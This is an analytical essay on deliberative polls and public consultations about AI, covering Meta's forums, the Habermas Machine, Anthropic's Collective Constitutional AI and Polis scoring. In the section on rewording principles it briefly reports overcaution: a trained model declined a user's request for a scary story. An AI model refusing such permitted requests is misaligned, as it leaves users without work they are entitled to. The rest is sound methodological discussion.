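Most people who answer surveys about AI do so alone, without hearing anyone disagree with them. In deliberative polling, participants answer a survey, discuss the questions with one another, and then answer again. James Fishkin, a political scientist, proposed the method in 1988. He now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run deliberative polls on AI with Meta and several other companies.

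### How a deliberative poll works

1. A polling company surveys a sample and asks who would join a discussion. The organisers invite some of the people who say yes to form the panel. The others become the control group, which answers the surveys but doesn't attend.
2. Panel members receive a briefing with specific proposals and arguments for and against each. An advisory committee checks it for balance.
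3. They discuss the proposals in small groups. A moderator, or a program doing the same job, manages the queue of speakers and takes the group through the arguments on both sides.
4. Each group writes questions, and experts who disagree with one another answer them in front of the whole panel.
5. Members answer the original survey again, in private. They don't have to agree on anything.
6. Researchers compare the panel's change of opinion with the control group's.

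A deliberative poll usually has a few hundred members, more than most citizens' assemblies, because it produces percentages rather than an agreed text.

The control group is needed because opinions also change without discussion. Suppose a developer surveys people twice on whether its chatbot should name the better-argued side in a political dispute. If newspapers report between the surveys that a rival's chatbot gave slanted answers about an election, people might change their minds even if they never discussed the question.

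| Group | In favour before | In favour after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 50% | 38% | −12 points |
| Control group | 51% | 44% | −7 points |

Support also fell by 7 points, presumably because of the news, among people who did not deliberate (the controls), so the event accounts for only 5 points of the panel's 12-point drop. This subtraction, called a difference in differences, assumes that the panel would have moved by the same 7 points without the event. The result has more random error than a percentage from a single survey because it combines four percentages. With 400 panel members and 240 controls, the margin of error is about 8 points if people's answers in the two surveys correlate at 0.5, so the 5-point difference could be due to chance.

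A control group shows how much the whole event changed opinion, but not which part of it caused the change. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury that considered a road through an Australian rainforest, and reported in 2003 that jurors changed their minds mostly while taking in the evidence, before the formal discussion began. If that is common, whoever writes the briefing has more influence than the most persuasive participant.

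### Meta's Community Forums

Meta held a forum on chatbots over a weekend in October 2023, with separate polls in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its opt-in panels, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as controls. Of those invited, 1,545 attended, and 1,108 controls completed the second survey.

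Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). These are some of the changes in average ratings:

| Country | Proposal | Panel | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user doesn't know | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| United States | The same | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
| Spain | Chatbots should use past conversations if users know and can delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
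| Germany | Chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
| United States | A chatbot with an entertaining personality should stick to that role | +0.58 | +0.30 | +0.28 |

The Brazilian result is the clearest, because the control group's views hardly changed. In the United States, support for using past conversations without the user's knowledge fell from 44 to 34 percent among panel members, but the control group's average rating also fell, by more than a third as much as the panel's.

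In the last row, the share of American panel members who wanted entertaining chatbots to stick to their role rose from 43 to 58 percent. The control group moved in the same direction, and the remaining difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the rise is not clear evidence that discussion had an effect. "Don't know" answers on the panel also fell from 24 to 13 percent, so much of the rise probably came from people forming an opinion rather than changing one.

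The German result is weaker than it looks. More than half of the difference comes from a fall in the control group, which had started 0.7 points higher than the panel. Groups that start apart partly by chance tend to move closer together, and the method counts that movement as an effect of discussion. The German groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the discussion began.

Across the 36 proposals and four countries, 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven, so discussion clearly changed some opinions. It had no detectable effect on most proposals, although control groups of this size could easily miss a small effect. Chang and colleagues regard the unchanged opinions as results too, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments.

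They also say the weighted results generalise to each country's population, and their evidence for this is less convincing. They checked whether the panel's initial views were typical by comparing them with the control group's, but everyone in the control group had also been willing to spend a weekend discussing AI. The roughly 10,900 people who told YouGov they weren't interested would have been a better comparison.

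Meta's next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. It had 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, participants broadly supported personalised AI within limits.

In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed glasses with a built-in AI assistant. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that opposition to glasses that continuously process their surroundings and automatically select what to record rose from 55 to 73 percent. Support fell only from 18 to 16 percent, so the new opponents came mainly from people who had been undecided or in the middle. The share who wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules for the glasses rose from 63 to 80 percent. The lab compares the panel with its control group only before the event, so some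 of these changes might have happened without the discussion.

Fishkin's argument depends on people becoming better informed, and the lab tested what participants had learned. The share who could say what it means for a language model to hallucinate (to state false information as fact) rose from 38 to 55 percent. The share who correctly answered what kind of data such models use rose only from 12 to 13 percent. People can judge a proposal about recording strangers without knowing what data models use, but a panel on training data would need to know much more.

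The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose by 1 to 12 points in all ten national samples across the three forums. The lab gives no control-group figures for this question. People may have discovered new uses for AI, or they may have warmed to AI after an enjoyable weekend organised by an AI company. An independent committee vetted the briefings, which makes slanted material less likely but doesn't rule out goodwill towards the host.

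These opinions also go out of date quickly. Before discussion, 50 percent of the American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, but 38 percent of those in 2025 did. That fall is larger than the rise either forum produced.

### The industry-wide forum and what the companies did

Also in November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India took part, and outside groups including CIP vetted the briefing. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about using them for medical and financial tasks, but became more open to this if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents to ask users about their cultural norms rather than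 guess. The lab has announced a larger forum for 2026 with more companies.

Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of what the company was already focusing on. If so, the forum gave Cohere no reason to change anything. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises the findings but names no product that changed because of them.

Meta has been more specific about its first chatbot forum. Broxmeyer (2024) wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, when the results came out, that the company's teams were reviewing them. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, credits the forum with influencing notifications that tell users about AI, the rules for what a chatbot remembers, and the choice of a more neutral default style. It also mentions an "overwhelming consensus"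 that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know. After discussion, support for that proposal ranged from 74 to 84 percent, and in Germany it had fallen slightly. In every country, more people supported a version that also let users see and delete their history.

Other results seem to have had less influence. More than 70 percent of participants in each country wanted chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, not romantic relationships. In August 2025 Reuters reported that internal Meta guidelines had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations even with children. Meta confirmed the guidelines were genuine and said it had removed those passages.

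Nobody outside Meta can tell which of its decisions the forums changed. A company could make this much easier to judge by announcing in advance what it would do if a proposal won, for example, two-thirds support.

### Unequal speaking and group pressure

Discussion can also distort opinion, because confident people may dominate it and dissenters may give in. In a study published in 2012, Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker tested the first possibility by having 94 five-person groups decide how to distribute income. When women were a minority and the group decided by majority vote, women spoke much less than their equal share. The gap largely disappeared when the group had to decide unanimously, so the rules of a discussion can affect who gets heard.

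The best-known evidence of group pressure comes from a Colorado study in which David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in separate groups. Afterward, the liberals were more liberal, the conservatives were more conservative, and members of each group agreed with one another more. Participants gave their final opinions anonymously, so politeness alone doesn't explain the shift.

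Those groups were like-minded people who had no briefing and no experts to question. A deliberative poll mixes people with different views and doesn't ask them for a joint verdict. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effects in 21 deliberative polls. Members did not regularly become more alike, become more extreme, or move towards the views of men or of richer and better-educated people. Fishkin has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the study covers far more groups than the Colorado experiment, under conditions much closer to those of the AI forums.

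Stanford's own software moderates the AI forums. It manages the speaking queue, encourages quiet members to speak and intervenes when someone is uncivil. More than 90 percent of participants in the forum on AI glasses agreed that the software gave everyone the opportunity to take part, but 20 percent agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. These figures measure participants' impressions. Since the software manages the queue, the organisers could also publish how long men and women, or graduates and non-graduates, actually spoke.

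The forum's results give slight, indirect evidence against domination by graduates. Average ratings differed significantly by education on one proposal before discussion and on seven afterwards. If graduates had pulled everyone else towards their own views, those differences should have shrunk, as they did between urban, suburban and rural participants, whose ratings differed significantly on ten proposals before discussion and two afterwards. The evidence on education is only slight because the panel had about 14 members who hadn't finished high school.

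Even harmless influence within groups makes a panel less precise than the same number of people answering separately, because members who have spent a weekend together no longer give independent answers. If the correlation between members' final answers within groups of ten is 0.05, the variance of the panel's average answer grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45. A panel of 400 is then about as precise as 276 people who answered separately.

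Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that people's views become less extreme in discussion because they have to justify them and hear other perspectives, not because of pressure to conform. The evidence from well-moderated, mixed groups mostly supports this claim. Assuming the same of an unmoderated online discussion would be risky, and the paper lists peer pressure and domination by a few voices among the obstacles to deliberating at scale.

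### The Habermas Machine

One way to prevent anyone from dominating a group's deliberation is to have its members take part without talking to each other. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with the Habermas Machine, which they described in *Science* in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It searches for a statement on a political question that a small group, typically of five people, can endorse.

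1. Each member privately writes an opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the best ones.
4. Members rate and rank those statements, then write critiques of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements in response to the critiques, and members choose among them.

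More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Groups preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. The mediators were ordinary participants working for a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional facilitator. Group members' positions also moved closer together during the process. A virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people, selected to match the British population, produced similar results.

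The voting rule gives a minority little protection. If one statement beats every other in pairwise comparisons, the rule always picks it, so in a group of five, three members who prefer the same statement to all the others will get it, however much the other two dislike it. The minority has more influence through its critiques. Tessler and colleagues estimated how much each person's writing had influenced the statements, using a numerical measure of text similarity. The revised statements reflected the minority's critiques more strongly than its share of the group would suggest, while still expressing the majority's position.

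This is encouraging, but similarity of wording is an imperfect measure of fair treatment. A statement can mention an objection and then dismiss it. It can also win wide support by being vague on the disputed point, as calls for "truthfulness" are, and a company would have trouble using such a statement as a rule for a chatbot. The system also doesn't check facts, and members never question an expert or one another, so they may converge without becoming better informed. Enríquez and colleagues warn that language models often underrepresent minority views when they summarise thousands of contributions, which are too many for anyone to check every critique.

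### Whether the panel still speaks for the public

Fishkin argues, most fully in *When the People Speak* (2009), that deliberative polls show what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to learn about a question and discuss it. The reasoning resembles that of a medical trial. The panel starts with roughly the same range of views as the population and then learns about the question and discusses it, so its final views estimate what the population would think after doing the same. Fishkin considers this a better guide to policy than an ordinary poll because, as Converse's work suggests, many of the answers in an ordinary poll come from people who have hardly thought about the question.

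Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, accepts that panel members may become well informed. But she argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that a panel can't claim authority both because it mirrors the public and because discussion has improved its views. The more discussion changes its members, the less they resemble everyone else. In the forum on AI glasses, the share of panel members who opposed continuous recording rose from 55 to 73 percent, while the public's views presumably stayed roughly the same.

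Suppose a blind woman who didn't attend wants glasses that constantly interpret her surroundings. Someone could tell her that people like her changed their minds, but 16 percent of the panel still supported such glasses after hearing every argument, and she can't know whether she would have too. She also can't vote the panel out. Lafont calls accepting the panel's judgement on these terms blind deference. Lafont adds that if governments let panels decide, nobody has to persuade the rest of the population, and the law drifts away from what people believe.

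One reply is to improve the prediction by running more panels. If five independent panels all turned against continuous recording, it would be hard to deny that the public probably would too. But even a perfect prediction that someone would consent isn't consent, so this reply addresses doubts about Fishkin's evidence more than it addresses Lafont's objection.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, defends panels with real power more directly in *Open Democracy* (2020). She argues that people already obey laws passed by legislators they voted against, after debates they didn't follow, and that a lottery at least gives everyone the same chance to serve. Lafont can answer that voters are able to remove a legislator, and that an equal chance means little when it is tiny. For an American adult, the chance of a seat on a panel of 400 is about 1 in 650,000.

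Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argued in 2012 that deference to a panel need not be blind. People who lack the time to study a question may have good reasons to trust ordinary citizens who have studied it and have no career or money at stake, much as shoppers trust an independent product test. People who trust the panel can still make up their own minds. This reply seems the strongest, partly because the panel only advises, and its authority depends on whether people find it trustworthy.

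Lafont accepts panels in this role and recommends using them to challenge existing policy, alert the public to neglected problems and start debates early. Oregon has tried something similar. In 2010 a panel of 24 voters studied a ballot measure on longer prison sentences and opposed it by 21 to 3, and the state printed their reasons in the guide it sends to every voter. In an experiment by John Gastil and colleagues, people who read the panel's statement were much less likely to support the measure than people who didn't, as Fishkin would expect. The decision remained with the voters, as Lafont would want, and they passed the measure with about 57 percent of the vote.

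Panels can also advise officials. In October 2025, when most states were considering their own AI bills, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab polled 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado on the proposals in Colorado's AI law (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*).

The closest precedent for a company is probably the eight deliberative polls that Texas electricity utilities held in the late 1990s. On average, the share of customers willing to pay somewhat more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent, and the utilities and their regulators used the results in plans that led to large investments in wind power. Customers who had never attended also shared the cost, but public regulators had authorized this, and the AI forums have no equivalent regulators.

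Lafont's argument is about governments, where a powerful panel takes decisions away from voters or their representatives. At an AI company, staff would otherwise make the decision, so a panel takes no power from the public. But it can give the company authority it hasn't earned. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have commissioned such projects. Meta selected the four countries for its 2023 forum and decided afterwards how to use the results. If Meta cites the forum only for decisions that participants happened to support, it makes those decisions look more legitimate without giving the participants any influence.

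How much this matters depends on the kind of rule the company makes. If the panel's view determines only the default setting, the blind woman can turn continuous processing on without deferring to anyone. If it determines a fixed rule, she loses that choice because of a discussion she didn't hear. In that case, the company should at least publish the arguments that persuaded the panel and give her a way to contest the rule.

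## How thousands of votes become a short list of principles

Forty people in a room can argue over a draft until they have a text they accept, but when a thousand people answer separately, somebody else has to turn their statements and votes into rules. The best-documented example is the public constitution that Anthropic and CIP made in 2023. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) described every step in *Collective Constitutional AI* and published the votes, so readers can trace what each step kept.

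| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Participants' submissions | 1,127 statements |
| After moderation | 275 statements |
| After selection for agreement | 95 distinct ideas |
| After merging and rewording | 75 principles |

### Collecting the statements

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow a quota for race. Two screening questions limited the sample to people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read about it in the news in the past four months. The researchers added this filter because pilots without it had attracted spam. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But recently reading about and discussing generative AI is a much stricter requirement than having heard of one chatbot, so the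 bias may be larger than they thought.

Participants used Polis, an open-source website for consulting large groups. It shows one statement at a time, and the participant votes "agree", "disagree" or "pass". In Anthropic's version, people had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement of their own. The researchers wrote 21 seed statements so that the first participants had something to vote on. Seven of these drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Others were meant to cover contested issues, such as whether the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities.

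Moderators removed about three-quarters of the submissions because they were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, unclear or irrelevant. They rejected as irrelevant a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, which a chatbot could not do in 2023. An AI agent that can send emails could do it, so the same proposal would now raise a serious question. The moderators' rule was reasonable at the time, but it limited the public to requests that suited the product as it existed then.

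Huang and colleagues doubt that the seed statements made a material difference, because the pool eventually grew to 275 statements. The final list gives some reason to disagree, since nine of the 21 seeds appear among its 75 principles in nearly the same words, some of them merged with similar statements from participants. The public might have suggested several of these anyway, such as being helpful, but seems less likely to have thought of telling a chatbot not to endorse torture or slavery.

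Anthropic's constitution inspired one seed statement, on the human rights to freedom, equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination. *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the resulting principle as an example of how the public's list resembles the company's. Anthropic estimates that the two documents overlap by roughly 50 percent, but part of that overlap originated in its own constitution.

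### A table that is mostly empty

The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The published accounts give an average of 34 per person, but that is the average number of votes per submitted statement.) If everyone had voted on all 275 statements, there would have been 275,550 votes, so the participants cast at most about 14 percent of the possible votes. The true figure may be lower, because some votes may have gone to statements that moderators later removed.

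On average, then, about 139 people voted on each statement, but the votes are unlikely to be spread evenly. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) report in *Polis* that the standard software picks the next statement at random, with better odds for statements that are new, help to tell participants apart, or have high agreement. The formula squares the agreement rate, so if two established statements are otherwise alike and one has twice the agreement of the other, participants see it four times as often. This uses people's time well if the aim is to find common ground, but it leaves the weakest evidence on the statements that people dislike.

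Statements that arrive late also collect fewer votes. Seed statements are there from the start, which may have given them another small advantage.

### How Polis finds opinion groups

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups using only their votes. It doesn't use their age, sex or politics, or the text of the statements.

1. It codes each vote as +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Where someone hasn't voted on a statement, it fills in the average of the votes that others cast on it.
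2. Each participant is now a row of numbers, one for each statement, which amounts to a point in a space with 275 dimensions. Principal components analysis finds the direction in which these points are most spread out, and then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. Polis uses the two directions as the axes of a flat map.
3. People who voted on few statements have mostly average values, so they land near the middle of the map. Polis moves them outwards by the square root of the total number of statements divided by the number they voted on. For someone with 38 votes out of 275, that means multiplying their distance from the middle by about 2.7.
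4. A method called k-means clustering then forms the groups. It places a given number of centres on the map, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until little changes. Polis tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the number that separates people best.

On the map, two people are close together if they tended to vote alike. In a 2015 Taiwanese consultation on Uber, with 1,238 participants after data cleaning, the map's first axis separated Uber's supporters from its opponents and captured 22 percent of the variation in votes. The second axis captured about 6 percent, and the map left out the other 72 percent. A small group of blind participants who voted alike on three statements about accessibility, and like everyone else on the rest, would hardly affect either axis, and Polis would scatter them among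 the larger groups.

The method also always finds at least two groups, even if opinions don't divide into distinct clusters. Anthropic's consultation produced two. That alone does not show that Americans are split into two groups over chatbots, and Huang and colleagues found high agreement on most statements. They chose not to break the votes down by demographic traits, partly for privacy. Support for a principle from both groups therefore doesn't show that, say, Black and white participants both supported it.

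Small and colleagues call their correction for missing votes somewhat ad hoc and note that the lottery for choosing statements violates the correction's assumptions. These weaknesses matter more for Anthropic's project than they would if everybody had voted on every statement, because averages fill 86 percent of the table.

### Group-aware consensus

To decide which statements to keep, the researchers used a Polis score called group-aware consensus. For each opinion group, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees with the statement, and then multiplies the results:

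score = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2) × …

A statement's score is the chance that people picked at random, one from each group, would all agree with it. In Anthropic's consultation, scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70, and a statement needed about 0.723 to be included in the list of principles.

| Agreement within each group | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
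| 86% and 86% | 0.740 | in |
| 85% and 85% | 0.7225 | just misses |
| 98% and 74% | 0.725 | in |
| 85%, 85% and 85% | 0.614 | out |
| 95% of a large group, 30% of a small one | 0.285 | out |

The last row shows why the score multiplies the groups' agreement rates. If the large group contains 90 percent of participants, the statement has 88.5 percent support overall and would win an ordinary vote. Multiplication gives the small group the same influence as the large one, so its opposition is enough to keep the statement out. To pass at 0.723, a statement must have at least 72.3 percent agreement in every group that Polis has found.

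In the fourth row, adding a third group lowers the score even though nobody's opinion of the statement has changed. To reach 0.723, a statement needs about 85 percent agreement in each of two groups, 90 percent in each of three, or 94 percent in each of five. The number of groups depends on how clearly the points on the map separate, so a fixed cutoff can be strict or lenient for reasons unrelated to the statement.

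Passing on a statement counts against it as much as disagreeing does. If 80 percent of each group agree and the other 20 percent pass because they are unsure, the statement scores 0.64 and is excluded, even though no one disagrees with it. A statement is included if 86 percent of each group agree and 14 percent disagree. A developer could reasonably prefer the first statement.

A statement can also miss the cutoff because few people voted on it. Polis adds one imaginary "agree" vote and one imaginary vote that isn't "agree" to each group's tally, so a statement without votes starts with an estimated agreement of one half. If four people in each of two groups vote on a statement submitted late and all eight agree, each group's estimate is 5/6. The statement's score is the product of the two estimates, 0.69, which is below the cutoff.

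Random error is a bigger concern than these quirks. Suppose a statement has the average 139 votes, split evenly between two groups of voters, and 85 percent of each group agree. If those voters are a random sample of their groups, the score's margin of error is about plus or minus 0.10. The median statement scored 0.70, very close to the cutoff, so chance probably decided whether many statements entered the constitution. Chance is much less likely to have decided this for the statements at the top of the list.

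### Why the list stopped at 95 ideas

Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then went down the ranking of public statements until they had 95 as well. The score of the last statement included, 0.723, became the effective cutoff, so it doesn't mark a point where agreement becomes sufficient.

The researchers matched the length of Anthropic's constitution for two practical reasons. The training software had worked with a constitution of that length, and they wanted to compare two models whose constitutions differed in content rather than size. Those are good reasons for an experiment but weak support for a claim about public values, because if Anthropic's staff had written a document with 60 ideas, the public's list would apparently have had 60 too. The paper mentions alternatives, including keeping every statement and using those with higher scores more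 often in training. That approach would have avoided a sharp cutoff in the part of the ranking where scores were closest together.

### Merging and rewording

Many of the surviving statements overlapped. Three researchers independently grouped the duplicates, settled their differences by discussion, and wrote combined versions. They then rewrote each statement as an instruction to choose between two responses, the form the training method uses.

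| What people voted on | What went into training | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Three statements on balance, one of them only about the political spectrum | Prefer balanced information on all sides of a situation | A statement about politics became part of a rule for every subject |
| The AI should provide facts and all possible solutions | Prefer the response most grounded in facts and most accurate | The request for all possible solutions disappeared |
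| The AI should be law-abiding; it should never override the law | Prefer the response that is as law-abiding as possible | A prohibition became a matter of degree |
| The AI should be respectful | Prefer the most respectful response | A minimum standard became something to maximise |

Each change is small, and the researchers clearly tried to stay close to the original words, but participants never voted on the new versions. The last two rows also show how nearly every principle was changed from a rule into a comparison. If two responses both do X, "never do X" rules out both, whereas "choose the response that does X least" still selects one. Someone who agrees that a chatbot should be respectful has not asked for the most respectful answer possible. One principle favours the least scary response, and the model trained on the list later declined to tell a scary story a user had requested.

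Merging also determined how much each theme counts. This training method draws one principle at random for each comparison, so a theme with more principles has more influence. In the published table of merged statements, 13 statements on honesty and accuracy became eight principles, while three on accessibility for people with disabilities became one, so honesty gets eight times the weight of accessibility. Nobody asked the public whether it wanted this weighting, though it might, since more people wrote about honesty. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for some principles mattering more to people than others. They merged duplicates to avoid favouring an idea just because many people had submitted it, but they only partly succeeded, since eight near-synonyms for honesty remained on the list.

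The record is careful but has gaps. For the principle on accepting people of different races, ages and religions, the table mistakenly lists the source statements for a different one, so a reader can't trace where the principle came from.

### Which questions dropped out

Selecting for agreement removed unpopular statements, such as a proposal that the AI should be an ordained minister. It also removed statements that split the two opinion groups, such as the claims that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare.

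The resulting list includes both sides of the dispute. One of the 75 principles favours the response that most encourages the common good, and another favours the response that most respects human autonomy. People in both groups could accept each principle on its own. They disagreed about which should take priority, but the list doesn't show this because the score discarded that disagreement.

The selection systematically left out the more contentious seed statements. The researchers had tagged eight of the 21 as potentially controversial, on subjects such as free speech, historical injustice and democracy. Nine of the other 13 made it into the constitution, but none of these eight did, although one principle does mention conspiracy theories.

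Vague statements do well under such a rule. One principle in the constitution is to prefer the response with "the most good qualities", and others are to prefer the most worthwhile, the most acceptable or the more convenient response. Few people would probably vote against any of these, and a model could probably learn little from them. Anthropic's own list included definite rules, such as not offering medical advice, but a seed statement against appearing to give professional advice was among those that failed.

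Small differences in wording can turn a disputed statement into one that most people accept. In the Taiwanese consultation, Uber's opponents rejected the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but accepted that taxi service could improve. The agreement Polis finds is therefore often on the gentler version of a question. This was useful in Taiwan because people met to discuss the results before the government made rules, whereas Anthropic used its results as the final text. *Opinion Groups*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, describes the groups as a way for participants to see where others stand and find common ground.

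Huang and colleagues say they left conflicts between principles to the model. For the user who wants a schedule for a five-day fast, a principle on autonomy conflicts with a principle against encouraging self-harm, and the public's votes don't indicate how to balance the two. Since training applies one principle at a time, some comparisons would push the model one way and some the other. Its eventual behaviour would depend on how often each kind of principle came up, what the model already tended to do, and which examples the developer used.

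The paper also presents the low level of disagreement as encouraging. Its polarisation index is 1 minus the gap between the share who agree and the share who disagree, so 0 means unanimity and 1 an even split. The median was 0.25. But the index ignores differences between groups. If 95 percent of a group making up 90 percent of participants supported a statement, but only 30 percent of the rest did, and everyone else disagreed, it would score 0.23 and look less divisive than the median statement. The index also covers only the statements that people thought to write, and most people asked for rules for a chatbot will write something decent. The low median therefore doesn't show that Americans agree about how a chatbot should handle immigration.

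### The case for shared ground

A serious argument for choosing principles that every group accepts is that they impose the least on people. A developer has to ship some default behaviour to everyone, so a default that one group rejects will be imposed on that group. This is close to Gabriel's idea of an overlapping consensus. Huang and colleagues add the practical point that people are less likely to reject the whole process if no group finds its views overruled.

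The statement with 88.5 percent support becomes a rule under a simple majority, even though most of the small group opposes it, but not under group-aware consensus. The broad agreement that group-aware consensus requires would also survive a sizeable survey error.

A list limited to statements that people agree on leaves out disputed questions, but a chatbot can't leave those questions unanswered in the way that a constitution can. When a user asks about abortion, the chatbot will say something, and even a refusal is a choice that some people dislike. If the public's list doesn't cover the question, the developer's other training determines the answer. Agreement is therefore a good test for what to put on the list, but the disputed statements are still worth keeping. A developer could publish them with each group's votes, and treat them as candidates for user-controlled settings or as questions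 for a panel to discuss. Anthropic's data already contained all the information needed for this.

### A slate in proportion to the groups

Other researchers have tried to represent disagreement instead of filtering it out. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) look for a slate, a short set of statements that together cover the range of opinion and give each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

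Suppose 100 people have written down their opinions and the slate has room for five statements. Each statement should then stand for 20 people.

1. A language model reads the opinions and drafts a statement that some 20 people would all rate as highly as possible.
2. The process assigns those 20 people to the statement and sets them aside.
3. It repeats the search among the remaining 80, then 60, and so on, until the slate is full.

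The size of the target group strongly affects what the model produces. A model that had to satisfy all 100 people would produce only what everyone could accept, while one that had to satisfy a single person might produce an eccentric view that nobody else shares.

The process aims for a property called balanced justified representation. It means that no group of 20 people would all rate the same statement at, say, 4 or higher while each of them is assigned a statement they rate below 4. The same must be true at every other rating level. Fish and colleagues prove that the process achieves this if the language model always finds the best statement and predicts people's ratings correctly. Real models do neither perfectly, so the researchers test the two abilities separately.

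The researchers tested the process on abortion policy, using the opinions of a hundred Americans to produce five statements. They then recruited another hundred people and matched them to the statements in equal groups. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. The sample is small, but abortion is one of the hardest tests in American politics, and a score that rewards agreement across groups would probably have kept very few statements.

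Changing the selection rule alone would not have produced a similar result from Anthropic's votes. Suppose 90 of 100 people agree that a chatbot should be polite. Justified representation, an older and weaker standard, requires that in any group of 20 who share an approved statement, at least one member approves something on the slate. Any 20 people include at least 10 who approve the politeness statement, so that statement satisfies the standard by itself. Fish and colleagues avoid this by having people rate how fully a statement expresses their whole view of the subject. They write that if statements covered only parts of a view, the method would produce "vague, inoffensive statements", a description that fits much of the public constitution.

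Readers can also take the space a view gets on the slate as a sign of how common it is. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) consider a slate with one statement for a position and one against it. This slate covers everyone, but if 90 percent of people hold the first view, giving both views equal space is misleading. Their method accounts for the space each statement takes up and divides the available space by how common each opinion is.

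A slate describes people's views, but a developer still has to work out from it how a model should behave. Five statements on abortion can show the developer which positions a chatbot should set out and roughly how common they are, but not whether it should name the best-argued one. There may be no answer to that question that represents everyone, so somebody has to choose whether to set a default, let users decide or hold a vote.

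### Comparing the selection rules

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, applied several rules for selecting opinions to the same data, Americans' answers to six questions about protest. The answers came from Remesh, another platform for large consultations, where participants write opinions and vote on a few written by others. The paper's main measure is the share of participants who approve none of the selected opinions.

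On four of the questions, more than 95 percent of people approved at least one of five opinions picked at random, so the choice of rule hardly matters there. On the other two, less than 80 percent did, and the rules performed differently.

| Rule | What it selects | Result on the two divisive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | the opinions with the most approvals | no better than random selection at including people, and sometimes worse |
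| Bridging | opinions whose lowest approval in any political group is highest | better than engagement, usually behind the proportional rules |
| Diversity | opinions that differ most in who approves them | best coverage of the range of opinion, with no guarantee of proportion |
| Proportional | opinions that satisfy justified representation or its balanced version | large gains when the list is very short |
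| Proportional and diverse | the same, while avoiding near-duplicates | usually the fewest people left out with two or three opinions |

Engagement does badly because the most popular opinions tend to have the same supporters, so choosing five of them pleases the same large group each time. Bridging is the method most similar to group-aware consensus, but it uses only the support of the least favourable group instead of multiplying the support of all groups. It also groups people by their stated politics instead of their votes.

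No rule won on every measure. Bridging found the opinions that all political groups could best accept, as it is designed to, and the diversity rule sometimes left out fewer people than the proportional rules when the lists were somewhat longer. The last rule in the table is the researchers' own, and only two questions were hard enough to separate the rules, so its lead needs confirmation, but the researchers found the same pattern in data from a virtual citizens' assembly in Britain. Remesh estimates most of the votes instead of collecting them, but those estimates are unlikely to have produced the result, because the British data had no missing votes.

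Which rule a developer should use depends on what the list is for. Bridging or group-aware consensus suits a short list of fixed principles that must apply to everyone. A proportional rule suits a report on what the public thinks, or a set of options for users to choose from. Anthropic's project used the first kind of rule but described the result as the public's constitution, which sounds more like the result of a proportional rule.

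### When a language model writes the summary

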